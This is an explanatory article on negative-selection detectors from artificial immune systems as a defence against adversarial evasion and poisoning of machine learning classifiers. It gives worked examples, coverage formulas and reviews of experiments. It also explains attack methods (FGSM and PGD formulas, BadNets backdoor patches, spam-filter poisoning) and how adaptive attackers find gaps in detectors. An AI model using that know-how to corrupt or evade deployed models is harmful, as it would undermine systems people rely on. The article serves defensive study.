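# Negative detectors as a defence against adversarial data manipulation in machine learning

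## Adversarial manipulation and detection from normal data alone

A negative detector is a pattern, or a region in a space of data, that a program generates from normal examples so that it matches none of them. Anything it matches later counts as abnormal. Computer scientists borrowed the idea from immunology in 1994 to detect altered files. *Using Negative Detectors for Identifying Adversarial Data Manipulation in Machine Learning* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) applies it to screening the inputs of machine learning models for manipulated data. The method's main advantage is that it needs clean data but no examples of attacks.

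### Evasion and poisoning

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign a new input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of several classes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, separates attacks on a model during training from attacks on a model already in use.

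In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use so that the model errs, without changing the model itself. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Eykholt and colleagues made some by putting black and white stickers on road signs. People could still read the signs, but the classifier misclassified them.

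A poisoning attack comes earlier and targets the training data. Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter with spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and blocked more legitimate email.

Backdoor attacks manipulate data both during training and when the model is in use. In the 2017 BadNets attack, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and assigned any later image containing the patch to it. Its behaviour on images without the patch did not reveal the attack.

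### How attackers construct the change

Research on evasion usually limits the size of the change. If x is the original input and δ the change, the attacker submits x + δ and must keep ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The size ‖δ‖ can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

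When pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker shift every pixel by almost a third of the full range. The follow-up to the 2021 proposal, *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2022), gives 0.3 as the standard budget for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

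Seven attacks recur in tests of negative detectors. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is the simplest and fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the model's error on the input x with the correct label y, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of that error for each pixel. FGSM moves every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the error. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) repeats this many times in smaller steps. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) also takes small steps, usually from a random starting point close to x, and after each step it moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside.

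Other attacks look for a small change instead of working within a fixed limit on its size. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the input and steps just across the nearest one. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the distance from the original and a penalty that falls as the model's output moves towards the wrong answer. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) ranks pixels by their influence on the output and changes only the most influential, so it tends to alter a few pixels by a large amount. HopSkipJump uses no gradient from the model. It submits inputs and uses only the returned labels to move along the class boundary towards the original image.

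FGSM adds noise to nearly every pixel, while Carlini-Wagner is designed to add as little as possible. A detector that catches one attack may well miss the other, and a single average over all attacks hides this.

Results at a fixed ε are useful for comparing defences, but they cover only one kind of attacker, and criminals do not keep their changes within a set limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients.

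### What the attacker knows

In a black-box attack the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model and can at most send it inputs and read the answers. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target, where they often work too. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters.

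An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence as well as the model. The NIST taxonomy includes this in the white-box case, but it is useful to distinguish the two when a detector sits beside a classifier. An attacker may know every parameter of the classifier and use PGD to compute an image that fools it, without knowing that a filter screens its inputs. A filter that catches this image has only been tested against an attacker who was not trying to evade it. Vassilev and colleagues note that many defences seemed effective against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and they recommend testing new defences against strong adaptive attacks.

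### Making models robust and catching bad inputs

One response to evasion is to change the model so that it still gives the right answer on manipulated inputs. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the data with the correct labels. This helps, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean inputs, and generating attacks repeatedly takes a lot of computation.

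Detection does not change the model. A separate check examines each input and rejects the suspicious ones or passes them to a person. This suits an organisation that cannot retrain its model, perhaps because it bought the model from somebody else. Detecting adversarial examples may not be easier than building a defence, even though a detector only has to notice that something is off and need not recover the right answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite recent work concluding that the two are equally hard.

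A detector's true positive rate is the share of manipulated inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every input has a perfect true positive rate. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. For example, if 10 of 10,000 inputs were manipulated, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would raise about 509 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be real.

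One way to train a detector is to use both clean data and attacks. Metzen and colleagues, for example, attached a small network to a classifier and trained it to tell genuine data from perturbed data. Such a detector is likely to recognise the kinds of attack used in its training, but how it will respond to attacks invented later is unknown.

A one-class detector learns from normal data alone and flags what does not fit. Many such detectors exist, and the review *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the Last Decade* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) compares negative detectors with some twenty alternatives. The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the normal data. An isolation forest splits the data at random, and a point is more suspect the fewer splits it takes to isolate it. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal inputs, so an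 input it rebuilds badly is suspect.

None of these methods needs a list of known attacks, so in principle a new attack is no harder to detect than an old one. However, they detect unusual data, whether or not it has been manipulated. They may flag a digit in eccentric handwriting and will miss a manipulated digit that looks ordinary.

Most other one-class methods model the normal data, or the region around them, which is called self. Negative detectors instead cover everything else, called non-self. If both descriptions were exact, the two approaches would give identical verdicts, but they make different errors when incomplete. *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (2008) notes that too few negative detectors lead to missed intrusions, whereas an incomplete model of self leads to false alarms. This is a drawback for a security tool, because an attack in a region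 without detectors gets through without raising an alarm.

### The immune analogy and the 2021 proposal

The body faces a similar problem with germs it has never encountered. T-cells are white blood cells whose surface receptors bind to foreign proteins. The body makes them by a partly random genetic process, so some inevitably have receptors that bind to its own proteins too. These cells die in the thymus, a small organ in the chest, before they can do harm, a process immunologists call negative selection. The T-cells that leave the thymus did not react to the body's own proteins there, so if one reacts later, the cause is probably something foreign.

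Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, copied the procedure in software. Their program generated random strings, discarded those that matched any part of a protected file, and kept the rest as detectors. If a detector later matched something in the file, the file had changed. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer system. Most antivirus programs of the time searched for the signatures of known viruses, which left them vulnerable to new ones. Forrest and colleagues wanted a system that would detect any deviation from self, and the case for one-class detection today is much the same.

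In the 1994 work, self was a file known exactly, so any difference from it was a change worth reporting. In machine learning, a classifier's clean data are only a sample. A new clean photograph will not exactly match any training image, but the detectors still have to let it through. Self therefore has to include some margin around the known examples, and someone has to choose its size. Forrest and colleagues thought their method was most relevant to data that stay fairly stable over time.

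Gupta and Dasgupta build their filters from the salient features of clean training data. They claim that the filters work with any model, need no knowledge of attacks, and cover the possible attack surface by describing what clean data are not. They report that in their experiments the filters detected a wide range of adversarial inputs and could update themselves against adaptive attacks. In the 2022 paper, negative detectors are part of a larger system that checks both a model's inputs and its outputs.

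For a defence of this sort to protect a model, four premises have to hold.

1. Detectors can cover non-self. Coverage is the share of non-self that at least one detector matches. It is seldom complete even in simple settings: D'haeseleer, in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, proved for a large class of matching rules (the tests that decide whether a detector matches a string) that some non-self strings are undetectable. These are called holes. Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and it is not obvious that any practical number of detectors could fill so much space.

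2. Manipulated data fall in non-self. Dasgupta and Gupta argue that they do, on the grounds that clean and adversarial images differ measurably in their noise and that outlier detectors can tell them apart. The difficulty is that an evasion attack aims to stay close to a clean input, and the smaller the budget, the closer it stays. If a manipulated image lands inside the region reserved for self, perfect coverage of everything else does no good.

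3. Attackers cannot find the gaps. This matters only so far as coverage falls short, but then it matters a great deal, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Forrest and colleagues saw that a virus assembled from pieces of the protected program would escape them. They thought such a virus very hard to write, and proposed cutting the data into pieces of a different length at each site. Dasgupta and Gupta accept that adaptive attacks can bypass a static defence. Their answer is to choose filters and outlier detectors at random for each input and to keep retraining them, in the hope that the attacker never has a fixed target.

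4. The normal data are clean. Detectors leave free whatever was in the data when they were generated, including anything an attacker had put there. Forrest and colleagues stated the condition outright: their method relies on a guarantee that the protected data are uncorrupted at that moment. A file fresh from its publisher may come with such a guarantee. Training data gathered from the internet generally do not, and a system that goes on learning from the inputs it accepts needs the guarantee again at every update.

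## How negative detectors are generated

Negative detectors were originally strings of bits, and later versions used circles and spheres. The string version is easier to learn from because there are so few strings of three or four bits that one can check them all by hand.

### The 1994 algorithm step by step

On disk, a file is one long string of zeros and ones. Forrest and colleagues cut this string into segments of l bits each and took the collection of segments as self. Their program then generated detectors in a phase they called censoring:

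1. Draw a random string of l bits.
2. Compare it with every segment in self.
3. Discard it if it matches any of them, and otherwise keep it as a detector.
4. Repeat until there are enough detectors.

In the monitoring phase, the program repeatedly compares the file's current segments with the detectors and reports any match. An unchanged file never causes a false alarm. The program misses deletions, because removing a segment leaves only segments that were already in self.

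Forrest and colleagues used the r-contiguous rule, under which two strings match if they agree in at least r adjacent positions. Requiring identical strings would be impractical, because each detector would catch only one of the more than four billion possible 32-bit strings. The strings 1101 and 0101 agree in their last three positions, so they match for any r up to 3. The strings 1101 and 1011 agree only in their first and last positions, so they do not match even at r = 2.

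In a small example from the 1994 paper, r = 2 and the protected string 1011011100110000 is split into the segments 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1000 is rejected because its last three bits match those of 0000, and 1100 is rejected because its last two bits do. The candidate 1101 becomes a detector because it does not match any segment in two adjacent positions.

If a virus changes 0011 to 0101, the detector 1101 raises an alarm because it shares the ending 101 with the new segment. If the virus changes 0011 to 0010 instead, the detector raises no alarm, since 1101 and 0010 differ in every position. Drawing more candidates would not help, because 1101 is the only one of the sixteen possible four-bit strings that passes censoring. It matches eight of the twelve non-self strings and leaves 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010 undetected.

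### Shorter detectors: the r-chunk rule

A detector can specify only part of a string. An r-chunk detector specifies r adjacent bits at a fixed position, leaves the rest blank, and matches every string that has those bits in that position. For example, the detector \*\*10, where asterisks mark blanks, matches any four-bit string that ends in 10.

A full-length detector under the r-contiguous rule combines l − r + 1 overlapping chunks. The detector 1101 consists of 11\*\*, \*10\* and \*\*01, and censoring would have rejected it if any of them had occurred in self. A chunk used separately only has to be absent from self itself. In the example above, \*\*10 occurs in no self segment, so it is a valid r-chunk detector, and it detects 0010, 0110 and 1010. No full-length detector could have included it, because the only middle pair absent from self is \*10\*, which has a 0 in third place where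 \*\*10 has a 1.

The system misses only 1000 when it uses all its permitted chunks. Textor's *Negative Selection Algorithms* provides software for both rules. The software counts how many permitted detectors match a string. This count serves as an anomaly score, so the user can choose a threshold instead of relying on a yes or no from a single detector.

### How many detectors, and at what cost

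For longer strings nobody can list the possibilities, so Forrest and colleagues worked with probabilities. The chance P that two random binary strings match under the r-contiguous rule is approximately

P ≈ 2^(−r) · [(l − r)/2 + 1]

The 1 in the brackets covers the case in which the first r bits agree, which has probability 2^(−r). A run of agreement can also begin at any of the l − r later positions, if the bit just before it disagrees, with probability 1/2, and the next r bits agree. Adding these cases gives the formula, which overcounts slightly because some pairs of strings contain two separate runs. With l = 32 and r = 8, it gives 13/256, or 0.0508, and the exact value is 0.0502.

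If the detectors are independent of one another, N of them all miss a random non-self string with probability (1 − P)^N. Setting this equal to an acceptable miss rate P_f and solving gives

N ≈ −ln(P_f) / P

For a miss rate of 10%, the formula gives 2.303/0.0508, or about 46 detectors. It does not include the size of the file. Forrest and colleagues concluded that the method could protect very large data sets efficiently.

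It is finding the 46 detectors that gets expensive. A random candidate has to avoid matching every one of the N_S self segments, which it does with probability (1 − P)^N_S. The expected number of candidates is therefore

N₀ = −ln(P_f) / [P · (1 − P)^N_S]

With 100 self segments, about one candidate in 180 survives, so the program has to draw about 8,300 candidates. With 200 segments, one in about 34,000 survives, and the program has to draw 1.5 million. (The exact value of P gives about 7,900 and 1.4 million.) Two hundred 32-bit segments make up a file of only 800 bytes, and every further 100 segments multiply the number of candidates by about 180.

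Forrest and colleagues tested these predictions on random strings. In each of 1,000 trials per setting, they generated self at random, produced 46 detectors, replaced one self segment with a random string and checked whether the detectors raised an alarm. With 8 self segments, the program needed 69 candidates on average, and the detectors missed 8.5% of the changes, close to the predicted 9.4%. With 128 segments, the program needed 34,915 candidates, close to the predicted 33,561, but the detectors missed 15.7% of the changes.

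The formula for the computation required was accurate, but the formula for the miss rate was not. D'haeseleer explains that as self grows, fewer strings pass censoring and the survivors overlap more in what they match. This violates the assumption of independence, so the miss-rate formula overestimates the detectors' coverage.

Generating detectors was much easier for real files than for random ones. For the DOS program more.com, which gave 655 self segments, the formulas imply that producing ten detectors at r = 9 would take over 100 million candidates, but Forrest and colleagues needed 7,274. Program code is repetitive, so it rules out far fewer candidates than random strings do. The ten detectors caught an infection by the Timid virus in essentially every run.

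That result makes the method look better than it is, though, because Timid creates about 76 non-self segments, and each gives the detectors another chance to raise an alarm. In a separate test on a compiled program, a single-character change was much harder to detect, and 100 detectors missed it 24% of the time. The single-character test is more relevant to a defence against attackers who change as little as possible.

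Later work removed most of the computation needed to generate string detectors. D'haeseleer gives an algorithm that first counts, for each chunk at each position, how many permitted strings can continue from it. These counts let the program number all permitted strings, pick a number at random and write out the corresponding detector without discarding any candidates. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of self and the number of detectors. However, it needs a table whose size grows with 2^r, so it still takes a lot of memory when the match length r is large.

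A slower, greedy version chooses each new detector to match as many still undetected strings as possible. For a miss rate of 10%, it needed 8% to 41% fewer detectors than the formula predicts. Textor stores all permitted detectors in one compressed structure, without generating them individually.

### Holes

Some strings match no permitted detector, and generating detectors faster cannot make them detectable. The smallest useful example has l = 3, r = 2 and a self set containing only 001 and 100.

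A detector must not begin with 00 or end in 01, because the self string 001 does both, and it must not begin with 10 or end in 00, because the self string 100 does both. That leaves four permitted detectors: 010, 011, 110 and 111. They cover four of the six non-self strings. The other two, 000 and 101, are holes. A detector could match 000 only by beginning or ending with 00, and 101 only by beginning with 10 or ending in 01, all of which are forbidden. Generating more detectors cannot cover these holes, and neither can using chunk detectors, since every chunk of 000 and 101 occurs in self.

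D'haeseleer's general construction takes two self strings that agree in r − 1 adjacent positions and exchanges everything to the right of the shared part. Every chunk of each new string already occurs in one of its parents, so any detector matching the new string would also match a parent. In the example, 001 and 100 share the middle 0, and exchanging their last bits gives 000 and 101.

How much space holes take up depends heavily on r. The table uses D'haeseleer's results for 250 random self segments of 32 bits and a target miss rate of 10%. The candidate counts come from Forrest and colleagues' formula.

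| Match length r | Detectors predicted by formula | Detectors needed by greedy algorithm | Random candidates predicted | Holes | Holes as share of all strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45 | target out of reach | 21 million | 518 million | 12% |
| 9 | 94 | 76 | 46,000 | 2.2 million | 0.05% |
| 10 | 196 | 153 | 3,700 | 24,911 | 0.0006% |
| 11 | 410 | 313 | 1,700 | 2,649 | 0.00006% |

At r = 8 the holes alone exceed the permitted 10%, so neither the 45 detectors given by the formula nor any larger number can meet that limit. Raising r to 9 almost eliminates the problem. Each detector then matches fewer strings, so the system needs more detectors, but candidates are far more likely to survive censoring. Forrest and colleagues found that the number of candidates is lowest when P is about 1/N_S, which here means r = 11 or 12.

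The last column assumes that non-self strings occur at random. Holes are recombinations of self strings, so they lie close to normal data, and holes that fill a small share of the whole space may make up a large share of the strings just outside self. D'haeseleer sees some advantage in this when the data are noisy, because a system that ignores strings very similar to self will raise fewer false alarms. He also points out that machines protecting the same data with the same matching rule all have the same holes, but machines with different values of r can detect strings that others miss.

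His more general remedy is to let detectors differ in specificity. Broad detectors can cover the open space efficiently, and narrow ones can fill the gaps near self. V-detector applies this idea to numerical data.

### From strings to distances

Strings suit files better than measurements. In binary, a pixel brightness of 127 is 01111111 and a brightness of 128 is 10000000. Nobody could see the difference, but the two strings differ in every bit. Matching bits is therefore a poor way to judge how similar two images are. According to Gupta and Dasgupta, negative selection moved to real numbers from 2002 onwards, with distance replacing string matching.

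In the real-valued version, each data item is a point whose n coordinates are features of the item, such as sensor measurements, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The choice of features largely determines whether normal and abnormal items lie in separate regions. A detector has a centre and a radius, and it matches any point whose Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the centre is less than the radius. In two dimensions a detector is a circle, in three a sphere, and in more than three a hypersphere.

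The margin around each known self sample is called the self radius, r_s. Detectors must not cover any space within this distance of a sample.

The simplest real-valued algorithm gives every detector the same radius. It draws a random point, discards it if any self sample lies within that radius, and otherwise keeps it as the centre of a detector. Clever Algorithms' *Negative Selection Algorithm* includes a runnable example in the unit square, where self is the region with both coordinates above 0.5. The program generates 150 self samples and 300 detectors with a radius of 0.05.

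The 300 circles have a total area of about 2.4, roughly three times the area they have to cover. Because their positions are random, many overlap, and by a rough calculation about one non-self point in twenty still lies outside all of them. Fewer circles could cover the open space if they were larger, but they would not fit into narrow spaces near self. Smaller circles would fit, but many more would be needed. The user also has to fix the number of detectors in advance, without knowing how much of the space they will cover.

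Several algorithms address this last problem. González, Dasgupta and Niño, in *A Randomized Real-Valued Negative Selection Algorithm*, estimate how many detectors the space requires and then spread them out with an optimisation procedure. V-detector sets the size and number of detectors together.

### V-detector

In *Augmented Negative Selection Algorithm with Variable-Coverage Detectors*, Ji and Dasgupta (2004) make each detector as large as the nearest self sample allows. If d is the distance from a candidate's centre to that sample, the detector's radius is d − r_s, where r_s is the self radius. Candidates farther from self therefore become larger detectors.

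The same random points that serve as candidates also measure coverage. A point that already lies inside a detector needs no new one, and a long run of such points suggests that little remains to cover. In pseudocode:

```
Input: self samples S, self radius rs, target coverage c0,
       largest plausible share of space taken by self cs,
       maximum number of detectors Tmax

D = empty set of detectors
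covered = 0
rejected = 0

repeat
    x = random point in the space
    if x lies inside a detector in D:
        covered = covered + 1
        rejected = 0
        if covered >= 1/(1 - c0): return D
    else:
        d = distance from x to the nearest sample in S
        r = d - rs
        if r > rs:
            add a detector with centre x and radius r to D
            covered = 0
            rejected = 0
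        else:
            rejected = rejected + 1
            if rejected > 1/(1 - cs): return D
until D contains more than Tmax detectors
return D
```

This listing differs from the published one in its counters. Read literally, the published version resets the count of covered points whenever a random point lands in self, where no detector can be placed, so a program that follows it might never register 99% coverage. It also resets the count of rejected points on every pass, so that count could never reach its limit.

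Generation normally ends when enough random points in a row have fallen inside existing detectors. A target coverage of 99% requires 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, such points in a row, and 99.99% requires 10,000. Generation can also end when the program reaches the maximum number of detectors, or when point after point is rejected for falling within self or its margins. In the last case, self and its margins fill nearly the whole space, probably because r_s is too large.

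The coverage estimate is fairly imprecise. If the detectors covered 98% of the space, a run of 100 covered points would still occur with a probability of 13%, and the program gets another chance at such a run after every detector it adds. At a true coverage of 95%, the probability falls to 0.6%. In *Estimating the detector coverage in a negative selection algorithm*, Ji and Dasgupta (2005) replaced the simple count with an estimate that has a stated level of statistical confidence. Their method works with any kind of detector, so it can also check detector sets generated by other algorithms.

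Another limitation is that the coverage estimate in the listing ignores rejected points, some of which lie outside the self radius in gaps too narrow for a new detector. Detectors also never reach within r_s of a self sample, so the user's choice of r_s makes any abnormal point that close to normal data a hole in the earlier sense. A reported coverage of 99% therefore refers only to the space outside these gaps and the self radius.

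### An example in two dimensions

Let self consist of three samples in the unit square, at (0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2), and let r_s be 0.1. Suppose the first five random points are the following.

| Random point | Distance to nearest self sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.80) | 0.707 | Detector A, with radius 0.607 |
| (0.50, 0.60) | not needed | Inside detector A, so one covered point |
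| (0.10, 0.70) | 0.447 | Detector B, with radius 0.347; the count returns to 0 |
| (0.30, 0.25) | 0.050 | Rejected, because it lies within the self radius |
| (0.20, 0.35) | 0.112 | Rejected, because its radius would be only 0.012 |

Detector A alone covers most of the square. The last point lies outside the self radius, but no detector is centred there because the algorithm requires a detector's radius to be larger than r_s. A later detector centred further from self may still cover the point.

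The system then receives two inputs, (0.60, 0.40) and (0.35, 0.37). The first is 0.447 from the centre of detector A, well inside its radius, so the system flags it. The second is 0.622 from the centre of A and 0.414 from the centre of B. Both distances exceed the corresponding radii, so the system passes the input, which is only 0.086 from its nearest self sample.

With a smaller self radius, r_s = 0.05, the same random points would give detector A a radius of 0.657, and the system would flag the second input. This would catch an attack if an attacker produced the input, but it would be a false alarm if the input is an ordinary one that happens to differ a little from three samples. The distances are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to distinguish them.

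Ji and Dasgupta ran larger experiments of this kind, in which self was a cross or a ring in the unit square. They trained on 100 random points from the shape, tested on 1,000 points from the whole square and averaged the results over 100 runs. As r_s rose from 0.01 to 0.2, both detections and false alarms fell. Lowering the target coverage from 99.99% to 99% greatly reduced the number of detectors and lowered the false alarm rate, with no significant difference in detection. The last part of the coverage comes largely from small detectors close to self, where new normal points are likely to fall.

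They also describe a "boundary dilemma". A sample in the middle of the cross can safely have a margin on every side, but half the margin around a sample at the edge lies outside the true self region and shields abnormal points from detection. The algorithm usually cannot identify the edge samples, so it treats all samples alike. *V-detector* (Ji and Dasgupta, 2009) offers an option that uses the training data as a whole to find the boundary more clearly.

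In *Artificial Immune Systems for Diagnostic Classification Problems*, Mange, Daniszewski and Dunn enlarge each detector until it touches a data point and then shrink it by a fixed factor. Larger detectors therefore leave wider margins, whereas V-detector leaves the same margin everywhere.

### What the settings trade

Ji and Dasgupta tested V-detector on the Iris data set, which has four measurements per flower and three species, and treated one species as normal. With virginica as the normal species and half of its flowers as training data, V-detector used 108 detectors on average. It detected 93.6% of the flowers from the other two species and raised false alarms on 13.2% of the virginica flowers. An earlier negative selection algorithm with 1,000 detectors detected 97.2% and raised false alarms on 33.3%. The comparison is approximate because the older algorithm measured distances over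 two coordinates at a time and its threshold was not quite equivalent to r_s.

When all the virginica flowers were used as training data, V-detector's false alarms fell to zero and its detection rate fell to 81.9%. The absence of false alarms is not very informative, because the normal flowers in the test were the same ones the detectors had been built to avoid. The lower detection rate is a real drawback. Each additional sample adds its own margin to self, so more normal data at a fixed r_s makes self larger, much as a larger r_s would.

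The table shows what usually happens when one setting increases and the others stay the same.

| Setting increased | Missed attacks | False alarms | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match length r (strings) | Fewer holes, but each detector matches less | More, if self is only a sample | More detectors needed |
| Number of detectors | Fewer, until only holes remain | More, if self is only a sample | Slower checking |
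| Self radius r_s | More | Fewer | Usually fewer detectors |
| Target coverage c0 | Somewhat fewer | More | Many more detectors |
| Number of normal samples | More, at a fixed r_s | Fewer | Slower generation |

When self is only a sample, nearly every setting that reduces missed attacks also produces more false alarms.

Ji and Dasgupta found 0.1 to be a typical value for r_s and thought 99% coverage necessary, but they expected the best values to depend on the data. A user without examples of attacks can measure the false alarm rate by holding back some clean data and counting how many items the detectors flag, but has no comparable way to measure missed attacks. The coverage estimate comes closest, but it samples the space evenly, unlike attackers. The estimate is also most informative when a few hundred random points are enough to explore the space, which is true of a square but much less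 clear for an image with hundreds of pixels.

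## Whether detectors can cover a high-dimensional space

A few hundred circles can fill most of a square. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, where a sphere fills far less of the space than most people would expect.

### The volume of a sphere

The largest ball that fits inside a cube with sides of length 1 has a radius of 1/2. In n dimensions, a ball of radius r has the volume

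V = rⁿ · π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1)

Here Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and Γ(n/2 + 1) is (n/2)! when n is even. With r = 1/2 and n = 2, the formula gives π/4, or 79% of the square. With n = 10 it gives 0.25%, and with n = 20 about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The centre of a face is always 1/2 from the centre of the cube, but a corner is √n/2 away, which is 0.7 in a square and 14 in 784 dimensions. In high dimensions, nearly all the cube's volume lies towards the corners, outside the ball.

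| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside its largest ball | Balls of that size needed to equal the cube's volume | Detectors of any size needed to surround one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 402 | 18 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 41 million | about 95 |
| 41 | 6 × 10⁻²² | 1.6 × 10²¹ | about 2,700 |
| 784 | about 10⁻⁸⁸⁹ | about 10⁸⁸⁹ | about 3 × 10⁵⁰ |

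The third column gives a minimum, because real detectors overlap. Reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies that minimum by 5ⁿ.

This count does not apply to V-detector, whose detectors grow until they approach the nearest self sample. In many dimensions, that sample is usually far away, so the detectors can be very large. Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, calculates that a sphere of radius 3 in 41 dimensions has about 50 billion times the volume of the unit cube. Ji and Dasgupta argued that variable sizes would cover the space with fewer detectors, and they were right about open space, but the space close to the normal data is hard to cover.

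The last column of the table shows why, and it holds for detectors of any size. A detector must stay at least the self radius, r_s, away from a normal sample well inside the cube. As the detector's centre moves further off, the detector can grow, and its near side flattens towards a plane at distance r_s from the sample. Of the points at distance 2r_s from the sample, this plane cuts off only those whose direction from the sample is within 60° of the detector's, because cos 60° = 1/2. That is a third of all directions in two dimensions, about one in 2,700 in 41 dimensions, and about one in 3 × 10⁵⁰ in 784 dimensions.

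Covering points closer to the sample takes even more detectors. At 1.1 times the self radius, surrounding a single sample in 41 dimensions takes more than 10¹⁶. A sample at a face or corner of the cube needs covering in fewer directions, and real attacks may use only a few of those. But someone who generates detectors without examples of attacks does not know which directions attacks will use.

### A test on network traffic

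In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), Kim and Bentley tried the string version on records with 33 fields. They took 15 to 20 minutes of traffic on a local network and summarised each connection by features such as its number of packets and any errors in the opening exchange. They sorted continuous values into numbered bins, so each detector was a string of 33 digits. The matching rule was again r-contiguous, with fields in place of bits.

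They used one small class of traffic as self, 192 connections from inside the network to the port that outside mail servers use. They generated detectors from 154 of these connections and kept the other 38 to measure false alarms. They then tested the detectors on 500 random strings and on attacks from recordings of four simulated intrusions, which were address spoofing, password guessing, scanning and network hopping.

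The formulas from the 1994 work predicted that, at r = 4, 955 candidates would yield the 535 detectors needed for a miss rate of 20%. But after a day, the program had found no valid detectors. Kim and Bentley then chose r = 9, because at that value two or three candidates were enough to produce a detector. Each detector still took about 70 seconds on a PC of the time, so a set of 1,000 took about 20 hours.

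On average over five runs, 1,000 detectors flagged between 14% and 16% of the records in each intrusion set and 2.3% of the random strings. They also flagged 12.6% of the unseen normal mail connections, only slightly below their rate for intrusions. Increasing the number of detectors from 500 to 1,000 raised intrusion detection by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

Kim and Bentley calculated that 80% detection would require 643,775,165 detectors and 1,429 years of computing. They seem to have misplaced a decimal point, since their formula gives 64 to 71 million detectors and roughly 150 years. Neither figure is very reliable, because the formula had already failed badly at r = 4. At r = 9, it implies that 1,000 detectors would catch about one random string in 40,000, but they caught one in 44. The formula also assumes that the fields are random and independent, which is probably far from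 true of network records. The similar alarm rates for attacks and normal traffic are better evidence against the method, because adding more detectors of the same kind would probably not separate the two.

They attributed part of the problem to the matching rule. Signs of an intrusion often lie in a combination of non-adjacent fields in the record, which the r-contiguous rule cannot express. However, the formulas for choosing the number of detectors no longer apply if a different rule is used.

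Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should only remove invalid detectors, as it does in the thymus, and that another process should produce competent ones. They proposed clonal selection, in which a program copies successful detectors with small random changes, much as the body copies immune cells that have met an invader. Judging which detectors are successful presumably requires some examples of attacks, which the original method did not need.

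### V-detector and its rivals

Stibor remarked that researchers had mostly compared negative selection algorithms with one another. He compared V-detector with two established statistical methods, the one-class support vector machine (SVM) and the Parzen window, which estimates the density of normal samples around a point. He also included a deliberately simple scheme that he called self-detectors, which accepts an input within r_s of any normal sample and flags everything else.

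The table shows some of his results, with the detection rate first and the false alarm rate second. The V-detector figures for the two small data sets come from Ji and Dasgupta.

| Data | Features | Normal data used for training | V-detector | Self-detectors | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, virginica as normal | 4 | 50% | 93.6% / 13.2% | 93.7% / 10.0% | 98.0% / 6.5% |
| Blood measurements | 4 | 25% | 58.0% / 2.6% | 59.4% / 5.1% | 63.3% / 5.7% |
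| Network connections | 41 | 100% | 2.7% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.8% / 1.0% |

With four features, no method is clearly best. The SVM depended heavily on its settings. The version that did so well on virginica detected only half of the other flowers when versicolor was the normal species. Stibor also chose some of the self-detectors' radii using labelled abnormal examples, which a real user might not have.

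The network connections come from the KDD Cup 1999 collection. Stibor drew 20 samples from it, each with 9,727 normal records and 39,256 attacks, and ran V-detector 20 times on each sample at six self radii. The average detection rate never exceeded 2.7%. The program stopped after generating one or two detectors.

His test makes the other methods look somewhat better than they are. He tested on the same normal records he had used for training, so neither the self-detectors nor V-detector could raise a false alarm. Almost 99% of the attacks in the collection are denial-of-service attacks, so the detection rates are weak evidence about other kinds. Still, V-detector was tested on the same attacks and missed nearly all of them.

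Stibor's explanation is that a few huge spheres reach only some of the cube's corners and leave much of its volume uncovered. This is hard to reconcile with the stopping rule, which required about 100 random points in a row to fall inside detectors at his setting of 99%. If half the cube had been uncovered, the chance of such a run would have been about 10⁻³⁰.

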